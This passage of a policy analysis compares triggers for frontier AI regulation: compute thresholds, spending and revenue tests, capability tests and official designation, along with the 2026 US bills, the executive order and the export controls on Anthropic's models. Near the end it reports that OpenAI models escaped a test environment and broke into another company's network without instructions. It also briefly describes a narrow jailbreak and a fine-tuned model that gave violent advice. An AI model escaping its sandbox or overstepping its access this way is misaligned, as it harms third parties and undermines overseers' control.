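A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as developers find ways to get more capability from the same amount of training.

Better algorithms are one way a capable model can fall below a compute threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite mixture-of-experts models and Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If a new method cuts the operations needed by two-thirds, a developer can use about 7×10^25 operations to build a model that used to take 2×10^26, and that equally capable model no longer counts as a frontier model in California.

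Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers instead of raw text, has a similar effect. In the EU, the small model's total need not include the operations that trained the large model, though it does include those that generated the answers if the answers are not public. This sensibly avoids counting the same training twice, but it can leave a small model far below the threshold even when it has much of the large model's ability.

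A developer can also spend more computation when someone uses the model, and neither the EU nor California counts that computation. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem step by step before answering and tends to do better on hard questions when it has more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release. Reasoning models also use more reinforcement learning during training, and the thresholds do count that computation. Industry observers put the share of training compute spent after the first, large run at 10% to 20% in 2025, up from about 1%.

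Many developers now combine models into larger systems, using software that divides up tasks and gives the models access to tools. If five models each took 3×10^25 operations to train, the total would be 1.5×10^26, but no single model would pass a 10^26 threshold. The EU guidelines would add up the models' training compute if the developer merged their weights into one model, but not if the models only exchanged messages.

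A developer might do this to avoid regulation. Toner and Fist compare it to bank customers who split large transactions into several below $10,000 to avoid a reporting duty. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that some companies could also stop training just below the threshold, leaving their models less reliable. Neither pair gives an example of an AI company doing so. A leading developer would probably lose more from a worse model than it would save on paperwork, but a company well behind the leaders might not.

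Caputo goes further, arguing that progress from scale alone may be ending, partly because the supply of text is limited. That would make compute thresholds much less useful, but the evidence was disputed when he wrote in early 2025. Scale also still matters as methods improve, since a developer can apply a better method to a larger run. Compute still indicates fairly well which companies could build the most capable models, but it is an increasingly poor guide to whether a model below the threshold is harmless.

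### Disputes over what to count

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that even a well-chosen threshold would be difficult to administer, because legislators would have to decide what counts as training. They ask several questions:

- Does the computation that generates synthetic data count?
- If a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier saved version, do the repeated operations count twice?
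- If a model keeps learning while people use it, does all of that use count as training?
- If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, does a new model with that design count as above the threshold too?

They accept that each question has possible answers, but expect states to choose different ones. The same model could then count as a frontier model in one state and not in another. Companies would pick the method that gave the lowest total, and officials would have to audit training records to stop them, with no direct gain in safety.

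The Commission's guidelines, published 11 days after their paper, answer the first question clearly. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. The guidelines do not mention restarted runs. They treat further development by the same company as part of the same model, which suggests that continual learning would count, but they don't define where use ends and training begins. They exclude from the count any computation that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans". It is unclear whether this exclusion applies if an AI system learns the lesson and designs the next model.

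Longer rules can solve most of the problem, and the EU has shown that officials can write them. Disputes over how to count compute also matter only near the threshold. Grok 3 would pass 10^26 under almost any method, because its estimated compute is more than four times that. For a model at 9×10^25, the choice of method could decide whether it passes, and California's short definition gives its developer little guidance.

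### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds concede that the measure is imperfect. They propose using it to decide which models deserve a closer look, then relying on other evidence. Toner and Fist considered compute useful but unlikely to be a complete solution, and participants in their workshops discussed adding benchmark results, energy use or numbers of users. Anthropic called California's threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it could miss some powerful models.

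The EU comes closer to this approach than the US states do, because developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models below the threshold. In California, a model trained with 9.9×10^25 operations is outside the law whatever it can do, and only the Legislature can change the definition.

The other common reply is to update the threshold regularly, but whether to raise or lower it depends on the law's purpose. If the law is for the most advanced models, legislators should raise the threshold as the frontier advances, or officials will spend their time on models that are far behind. If it is for models above a fixed level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because each year a developer needs fewer operations to reach that level. Toner and Fist distinguish these two meanings of "frontier" and prefer the first, since uncertainty is greatest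 about models that do things no earlier model could. The US state laws fit the second meaning better, because they define catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage. Under that meaning, a count of 200 models above 10^26 operations in 2030 would not by itself justify a higher threshold. Legislators would first need evidence that the older models had become harmless, for example because defences had improved.

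Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even a competent regulator could keep a compute threshold accurate. They would base the law's trigger on the company instead of the model, a proposal the next section examines.

### Low-revenue developers under compute and cost tests

Training compute identifies some developers that sales and user numbers miss. Inflection AI had too few German users for the Bundeskartellamt to review its deal with Microsoft, but the company reported that training its Inflection-2 model took 10^25 operations, right at the EU threshold.

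The developers of late 2026 have enough money to go well beyond that. At the prices in the worked example, the capacity Reflection AI rents for $150 million a month could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks if the company used all of it for one run. Safe Superintelligence's roughly $8 billion would pay for about 70 such runs. These are estimates of what the companies could afford. California might not learn the real figures, because a small frontier developer does not have to tell the state that it has passed the threshold.

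The example developer meets every compute and cost test in this section. At market prices of $2 per chip-hour and 50% utilisation, its training run of 2×10^26 operations would cost about $225 million, more than twice the cost threshold in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act. If the developer planned to release the model in the EU, the notification duty would apply, possibly before training began.

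If its researchers had found a way to train an equally capable model with a third of the operations, the total would have been about 7×10^25 and the cost about $75 million. Both figures would have been below the thresholds in the American texts, which include a $100 million cost threshold, but the number of operations would still have been well above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

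## Development spending as a trigger

An AI developer has to pay for staff, chips and data before it has anything to sell, so a trigger based on development spending can apply to a company with no revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed such a trigger in July 2025. A year later, a bill in Congress and a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) each used a version of it. The bill would put the example developer in its lowest tier, the blueprint would cover it fully, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure would leave it out.

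### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan call their approach entity-based regulation. A company's own characteristics would determine whether the law applies to it, and the duties would cover its work as a whole instead of one model at a time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the premise that much of the risk does not come from any single model. A foreign government could steal an unpublished training method and use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee could sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers could quietly abolish an internal check. Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable AI agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such information. A law that applied to each model separately could miss the danger of combining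 them.

They also assume that companies change more slowly than models. They counted five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025, and expect legislators without technical training to understand those companies' budgets more easily than their methods. Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because the developer could report regularly on new capabilities in any of its models. These reports would also help with the gradual changes to internal models that concern Kwon and Casper.

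The last premise is that spending shows frontier work before sales do. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not compare the two measures directly, but their example of a test depends on spending coming first. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models counts, so an insurer's spending on claims software would not. Because planned spending counts, the law could apply in January to a developer that has not yet bought its chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure as an example, and suggest that legislators could count only computing costs or add a compute threshold.

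Ball and Ramakrishnan look to finance for a precedent because they think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. American law regulates many banks and insurers as companies, with duties that depend partly on their size, but it regulates medicines product by product. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

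The comparison with banks works well for security and internal procedures, which can fail whether or not a developer has customers. It works less well for risks that depend on having customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that an attack on an AI system with hundreds of millions of users could disrupt businesses throughout the economy, much as the collapse of a large bank would. A laboratory with no product does not pose that danger. A bank's size also roughly indicates how much others would lose if it failed, whereas a research budget shows only how much a developer has spent.

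OpenAI and Anthropic were among the leading AI developers in 2023 and still are, but the number of well-funded newcomers is growing fast. A newcomer such as Discovery Loop can raise more than $1 billion in its first funding round, so a development spending threshold of $1 billion could soon cover several companies that are years behind the leaders.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Its lowest tier depends only on training compute. For the two upper tiers, a developer must also meet both a revenue condition and a spending condition.

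| Tier | Conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion in the past 36 months | In addition, publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; normally report every three months on catastrophic risks from internal use; register with the Commerce Department and pay a fee |
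| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion in the past 36 months | In addition, hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate, and publish that organisation's reports, which come at least every six months |

The revenue and spending totals include those of affiliates. Spending means amounts paid or incurred that are "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", however the company treats them in its accounts. Suppose a developer buys $900 million of chips for training and spreads the cost evenly over five years in its accounts. It would report an expense of $180 million a year, but the bill would count all $900 million at once.

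Developers would calculate both totals on the first day of every month, so coverage would follow growth much more closely than under the state laws. The company in the first section, with sales of $10 million in January and $5 million more each month, would pass $50 million in total sales in April. If it had also spent $1 billion, it would count as large from May 1. The state laws would not class it as large until 20 months later.

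The result is similar for OpenAI. Based on the revenue figures given earlier, the company would have passed the $50 million threshold by February 2023, instead of counting as large only in 2024. February 2023 was shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, but about half a year after it finished training the model.

The bill's lowest tier is stricter than the lowest tier in the state laws. The theft of a model's weights would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day would apply to every frontier developer, whereas the penalty sections in the state laws name only large ones. The Secretary of Commerce could also order any frontier developer to stop training or using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic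 risk.

The example developer would therefore have to report a theft of its model, and officials could order it to stop using the model internally. But it would not have to write a safety framework, hire an auditor or send regular reports on internal use. Without those reports, officials would have little warning that an emergency order was needed.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. He likes that licensed organisations would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate, which avoids fixing detailed technical standards in law. Only very large developers would have to undergo that assessment. A large developer's yearly audit would check whether it followed its own framework, although regulations would set minimum requirements for what the framework covers.

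LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later step. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September and hoped to add language on containing AI systems. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committees over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

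### The unexplained revenue floor

The FRONTIER Act joins the conditions with "and", so a developer with no sales cannot count as large, whatever it spends. Safe Superintelligence could spend all of the roughly $8 billion it has raised and stay in the lowest tier. Only large and very large developers have to join the bill's public register, so Safe Superintelligence would not be on it, although *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the register as a way to find out who is operating at frontier scale.

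The sponsors have not explained the revenue condition. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, gives the figures but no reason. Another sponsor, Scott Franklin, comes closest to giving one in a press release from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He says that "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" spares smaller innovators from red tape.

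That is a reason for the spending condition but not for the revenue floor, because the spending condition already exempts small companies. The floor makes a difference only for a developer that has spent at least $1 billion in three years and earned no more than $50 million, and such a company can afford an audit.

The revenue floor may be left over from the draft Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft set a minimum revenue even for basic frontier developers. The sponsors dropped that minimum from the lowest tier of the new bill, but the same $50 million figure appears in the tier above.

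A legislator could still defend the floor by arguing that a laboratory without customers should spend its money on research. That would be a fair reason to exempt it from duties that protect customers, but the duties at issue here concern internal use, theft and loss of control.

The bill would also make it harder for states to close the gap. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. California's yearly review could recommend treating well-funded laboratories as large developers, but the state could probably no longer act on that recommendation. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* calls this override of state law controversial.

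Federal officials could not lower the floor either. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, but could only raise them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware, many of which would be reasons to lower the thresholds. If a new method halved the cost of building a dangerous model, only Congress could reduce the $1 billion threshold to match. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay critical of the bill, makes the same complaint about the compute threshold.

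### A spending test without a revenue floor

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes a test with no revenue condition. The test covers any developer that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. Under the proposal, internal use counts as deployment. Government examiners would test each covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices from the outset, and the developer would report quarterly on how far it had automated its own research.

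ARI wants to limit these duties to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers", but the spending condition does little to narrow the group, because a single run of 10^26 operations costs about $113 million at the prices in the previous section. For now the condition mainly exempts developers that did their large run more than a year ago and have trained little since. Like SB 1047's cost test, it would exempt more developers as computing becomes cheaper. ARI proposes a regular review of the compute threshold but does not mention one for the dollar figure.

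The table applies all three tests to the example developer and to two real companies, using the figures from the first section.

| Test | Example developer | Safe Superintelligence | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: more than $1 billion last year, or planned for this year | Not covered, unless it plans to raise its yearly spending from about $600 million to over $1 billion | Unknown; likely if it spends Nvidia's money quickly | Probably covered; its rent for computing comes to $1.8 billion a year |
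| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Not covered; it has spent $1.2 billion but has no revenue | Not covered; no revenue | Unknown; seven months' rent exceeds $1 billion, but its revenue and training compute are not public |
| ARI: 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training | Covered | Unknown; training compute is not public | Unknown; it probably spends enough, but its training compute is not public |

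Four of the nine results are unknown because these companies publish so little, but the companies know their own figures and could apply the tests themselves. Thinking Machines Lab has a run rate above $100 million, so it earns $50 million in under six months and would soon lose the exemption that the revenue floor provides. Safe Superintelligence has raised several times as much money but would stay exempt because it has nothing to sell.

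Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion a year is high for a test meant to identify frontier work early. In one year, a developer could spend about $904 million on eight runs of 10^26 operations and nearly $100 million on everything else without passing it. The bill's spending threshold is $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year. Without the revenue floor, it would classify the example developer as large.

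### Split companies and free computing

A developer might try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among several companies, each spending less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. Courts can disregard a sham company, for instance, and banking law treats companies under common control as one group. They also expect such attempts to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

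This reply holds for companies with a common owner if the law defines control properly. The FRONTIER Act does not define control, and it describes an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns its AI laboratory directly. The omission is probably a drafting error, since the state laws also cover direct control, but a company's lawyers could still argue for the literal reading.

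Ball's own draft statute is clearer. It covers both direct and indirect control, and treats an owner as having control if the owner holds at least 25% of the votes, can appoint most of the board or otherwise has a controlling influence. If the bill used this definition and the example developer's investor held 25% of the votes, the investor's revenue would count and the developer would be large. Nvidia's reported investment in Safe Superintelligence would have bought only about 14% to 16%, so this definition would probably not change that company's position.

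Ball and Ramakrishnan do not discuss free or discounted computing, but in that case the objection holds against all three tests as written. At market prices, computing would have accounted for about $225 million of the example developer's $300 million in training costs. If its investor had donated the computing, the developer would have spent only $75 million and fallen below ARI's threshold, even though the model would have been the same.

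An investor that provides computing would normally want shares or future business in return. A company that pays for computing with shares has arguably incurred a cost under the FRONTIER Act, but the bill does not say how to value it. The bill also does not address discounts, so a developer that rents chips at half price would appear to spend half as much.

Legislators could solve this by valuing all computing at market prices, as SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have done. The same rule would help with chips the developer already owns. The FRONTIER Act's definition appears to count a chip once, when the developer buys it, so the purchase no longer counts toward the total after 36 months, even if the developer still uses the chip to train models.

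### Accounts that nobody checks

Development spending is harder to calculate than revenue. A developer uses the same chips and often the same engineers for research and for serving customers, so somebody has to decide how to divide the cost. Reflection AI's development spending would reach $1 billion in seven months if it used all the capacity it rents for development, but in 14 months if half the capacity served customers.

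Ball's draft statute counts expenses that are recognised under standard American accounting rules and "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, and it excludes general overhead. An outside auditor could check this figure more easily than one based on the FRONTIER Act's broader definition. But the word "predominantly" creates a new loophole, because a company that used a data centre for research 45% of the time could argue that none of the centre's cost counted.

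The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to report their spending when they register. The registration statement must list names, addresses, contacts and, for a private company, anyone who owns 5% or more. Only companies that already consider themselves large have to file one. A developer that spent $1.1 billion but calculated its spending as $950 million would not appear on the register, and officials would have no figure to question.

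A large developer without a safety framework could owe up to $1 million a day, which gives developers a reason to calculate their development spending honestly, but someone must first notice a mistake before a fine can follow. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the responsible office would be ["unprepared, underpowered"], and ARI criticises the lack of any route for employees to report violations. A finance employee may be the only person outside management who knows the true total.

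Ball and Ramakrishnan do not address this problem. They do note that few companies work at the frontier, which helps a little because officials could ask a dozen developers for their accounts. A simple remedy would be to require every frontier developer to file audited figures for its yearly revenue and development spending. This would cost little and would also show officials which companies are approaching a threshold.

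### Capable developers that spend little

No accounting rule can make a spending trigger cover a developer that really does spend little. When DeepSeek released R1, it had received less than half of the $1 billion threshold in both Ball and Ramakrishnan's test and the FRONTIER Act, and R1's base model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier may one day help many people build biological weapons, and that rules for the biggest spenders would then be inadequate. They argue that such rules would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose dangers of their own and society would still need to learn about them early. They admit they have no "very good answer" for the developers behind the frontier.

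Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a separate set of rules could cover the companies able to build the dangerous models, if there were few enough of them to manage. Governments could also restrict who may own or use such models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attacks, partly with the help of frontier models.

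Their answer is a good defence of special rules for the largest developers, but it does not justify relying on spending alone in a law like the FRONTIER Act. Like the state laws, the Act defines catastrophic risk by the harm a model could do, whatever the model cost.

The bill's lowest tier reduces the problem because it applies to anyone who passes 10^26 operations, however little they spend. But the more efficient training method imagined in the previous section could lower both computation and spending. If it also cut the example developer's spending to a third, or $400 million over three years, none of the three tests would cover the company, and it would not even be a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act.

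## Capability tests and official designation

Under a capability trigger, a law applies when a model can do specified things, such as break into protected computer networks, regardless of who built it or how much it cost. A more efficient training method could bring the example developer's model below the compute and spending thresholds, but a capability trigger would still cover the model if it could do those things.

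A capability trigger is closer to the law's purpose than one based on revenue, compute or spending, but it is harder to apply. A developer can look up its sales or count its chips, but finding out what a model can do requires testing it. Someone would have to test every developer's models to learn which developers the law covers.

### The Secure AI Act

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, or Secure AI Act, in the U.S. Senate. It defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The definition does not mention revenue, users, compute or cost.

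The words "could be modified" extend the definition to models that become dangerous only after someone fine-tunes them or removes their safeguards. The definition also covers systems that combine several models, which a compute threshold for single models can miss.

A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop and periodically revise tests to determine which capabilities meet the definition. Its members would come from five government bodies and from outside, including from AI companies. A provider would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, access to a frontier model and its weights at least 21 days before introducing the model into commerce. The provider would also have to enter the model in a register.

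The NSA could not block a release or order changes. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the agency would only offer guidance, which the provider could ignore. The bill does not specify what happens if the NSA does not finish its tests within 21 days, or how to settle disputes about the results. King & Spalding thought in July that the bill was unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends.

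A provider that withheld access would owe at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million over a full year. But the attorney general would first have to give it seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. This grace period protects a developer that honestly misjudged its model, and a developer that never checked would also lose little.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide what level of performance makes a model a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether each model qualifies.

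Designation is used in a voluntary scheme. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

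The scheme can reach a model earlier than Warner's bill would, because the developer may come forward before planning a release. It is also narrower, since a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part or if the criteria were too narrow.

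Outsiders cannot check the criteria. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but that the White House would not disclose its contents. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the questions outsiders could not answer.

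*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more favourable. It argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities. That is a good reason to build one, though secrecy makes it hard to tell whether this particular benchmark works.

### Designation under the EU AI Act

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the EU AI Act's *Article 51* also lets the European Commission designate a model below that threshold. The Commission must find that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. *Annex XIII*, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, sets out the criteria:

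- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or estimates of the training's cost, duration or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text or images
- the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
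- the number of registered end users

Only the fifth criterion measures capability directly. The last two concern impact, so the Commission could designate a fairly ordinary model because many businesses depend on it. Revenue is not a criterion, and users of a free model count. The Act doesn't assign fixed weights to the criteria, so the Commission has considerable discretion. The Commission has indicated that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents.

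The European Commission's power to designate models could be useful for a model such as DeepSeek's R1, whose base model, V3, fell below the EU's compute threshold. The Commission could consider R1's strong results on reasoning tests and the number of European businesses using it, without knowing DeepSeek's revenue.

It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model in this way. An anonymous website claims it did so three times in 2026, but there is no known official confirmation.

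*Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, allows a provider to ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after at least six months and only for objective, detailed and new reasons. A developer that thinks the original decision was wrong would need another route, such as the courts.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, the recently released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, through a different process. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

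Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Five senators described these events in an August letter, which Senator Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

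According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that essentially involved asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company for being unwilling to address the government's concerns. Both sides had an interest in their version, and the letter contained no technical findings to settle the dispute.

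Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security, in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

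The letter cited two provisions, and the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either supports it:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not identify any such use.
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It does not establish that using a model counts as an export.

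Export rules treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Fable's users receive answers, not the model's weights or code. The department could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay replies that the rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 also challenged the department's reading.

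Members of both parties objected that nobody knew the criteria. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Liccardo's office, four House members asked what standards the department had used and whether it had tested all models against them. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, are Republican sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

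The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the order had more to do with this dispute than with the model. The evidence for this is circumstantial. The Center for American Progress, one of the administration's harshest critics, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate. Anthropic also believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

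The order affected other developers too. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites this as confirmation that the supposedly voluntary scheme was a system of advance approval.

The department did not need to consider Anthropic's revenue and could have sent the same letter to a company with no sales. But the public was already using the models it acted on, and government testers had examined them before launch.

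### Testing a model before the law applies

Warner's bill would give the NSA access to frontier models, but the agency might need access to a model before it could determine whether the model counts as frontier. Until then, the developer would have to decide. The executive order lets developers ask the government, but this helps only with developers that choose to ask.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a public screen to show developers whether they face a review, followed by classified tests. Export rules for encryption worked similarly for decades. They stated the key length at which controls began, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer chooses the length of an encryption key, but nobody chooses exactly how good a model will be at hacking. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict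 before training ends whether the government will review a model. They can predict this from a compute screen but not from a capability test, so the capability trigger would need a simpler trigger that applies first.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, develops this idea into a duty to register. Hadfield first proposed it with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Developers that wanted to deploy a frontier model in a country would confidentially tell its government:

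- the model's size, training compute and amount of training data
- the nature and sources of that data
- the tests the developer has run on the model's behaviour and safety
- what the developer knows about the model's capabilities and risks

Registration would not require any new tests. It is meant to show officials what exists so they can work out what to test or regulate later. The original proposal put the threshold just above GPT-4, the largest model at the time, because governments had no knowledge of models beyond that point. The threshold was not meant to mark where models become dangerous.

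This makes the choice of threshold much less important. If the threshold is too low, some harmless developers fill in a form about facts they mostly know already. Even the seven-person startups Appenzeller worries about could probably manage that, although describing the sources of their training data might take some work. Under the proposal, officials who read a worrying entry would still need a separate legal power to test the model.

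Hadfield would enforce the duty partly through customers. A business that bought access to an unregistered model would face a penalty, much as employers do if they fail to check that a new employee is legally allowed to work. Customers' software might check the register every time it used the model, so suspending a registration could quickly halt the model's deployment. In June 2026, a system like this would have given the government a way designed to stop a release, but the government would still have needed rules on when to use it.

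### Developers that prefer not to know

A developer that suspects its model is good at designing pathogens might decide not to test it. This would not be a defence under Warner's bill, because the definition depends on what the model can do, whether or not the developer knows about it. But the developer would still have little reason to test, because the bill would give it seven days to correct a violation.

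Registration would require developers to list the tests they had run, with penalties for fraud or incomplete answers, so officials would notice if a large model had no biology test. Under Hadfield's proposal, officials could not force the developer to run one. A law that let officials test registered models themselves would deal with the problem better, because testing would no longer depend on whether the developer chose to do it.

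### Limits on official discretion

The power to designate models case by case lets officials address dangers that legislators did not foresee, much as a call-in power lets regulators review deals that the rules did not anticipate. But officials can also use it to punish a company they dislike or spare one they favour. Several proposals would limit this risk without making the tests public.

De Mooy proposes publishing the categories of capability that lead to designation and the standard of evidence, setting a maximum length for reviews, and allowing a release when time runs out unless officials invoke a specific legal power. Developers would receive written reasons and could appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

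The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not rely on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the government, and agencies would keep the final decision. The proposal would therefore do more to catch technical mistakes than to prevent political misuse. Written reasons and a right of appeal are better protection against misuse.

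Keeping capability tests secret has some justification, since a published hacking test could teach attackers or let developers train their models to pass. But officials can keep the questions secret and still announce what the test covers, such as breaking into power grids without human help.

### How reliably tests can sort models

Before a test can serve as a legal trigger, officials need to know how often it misses dangerous models and how often it flags harmless ones. There is little public evidence on either. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot measure its error rate. De Mooy notes that the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that assesses models, to stop publishing its reports.

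The dispute over Fable is one of the few public cases in which testers and officials reached different conclusions about the same model. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. By Anthropic's account, none found a jailbreak that worked broadly. The Commerce Department then apparently treated a narrow jailbreak as a threat to national security. The two sides seem to have disagreed mainly about how much the jailbreak mattered, which a test score cannot settle. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 had the same ability, a trigger based on that ability would have had to cover GPT-5.5 too.

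Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. According to the five senators, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so. That clearly shows the models can hack real systems. But a model that fails a hacking test might succeed with better instructions, more time or other tools. Training can also change a model in ways its developers did not intend. Hadfield mentions a model that, after researchers fine-tuned it on insecure code, advised a user to hire a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse.

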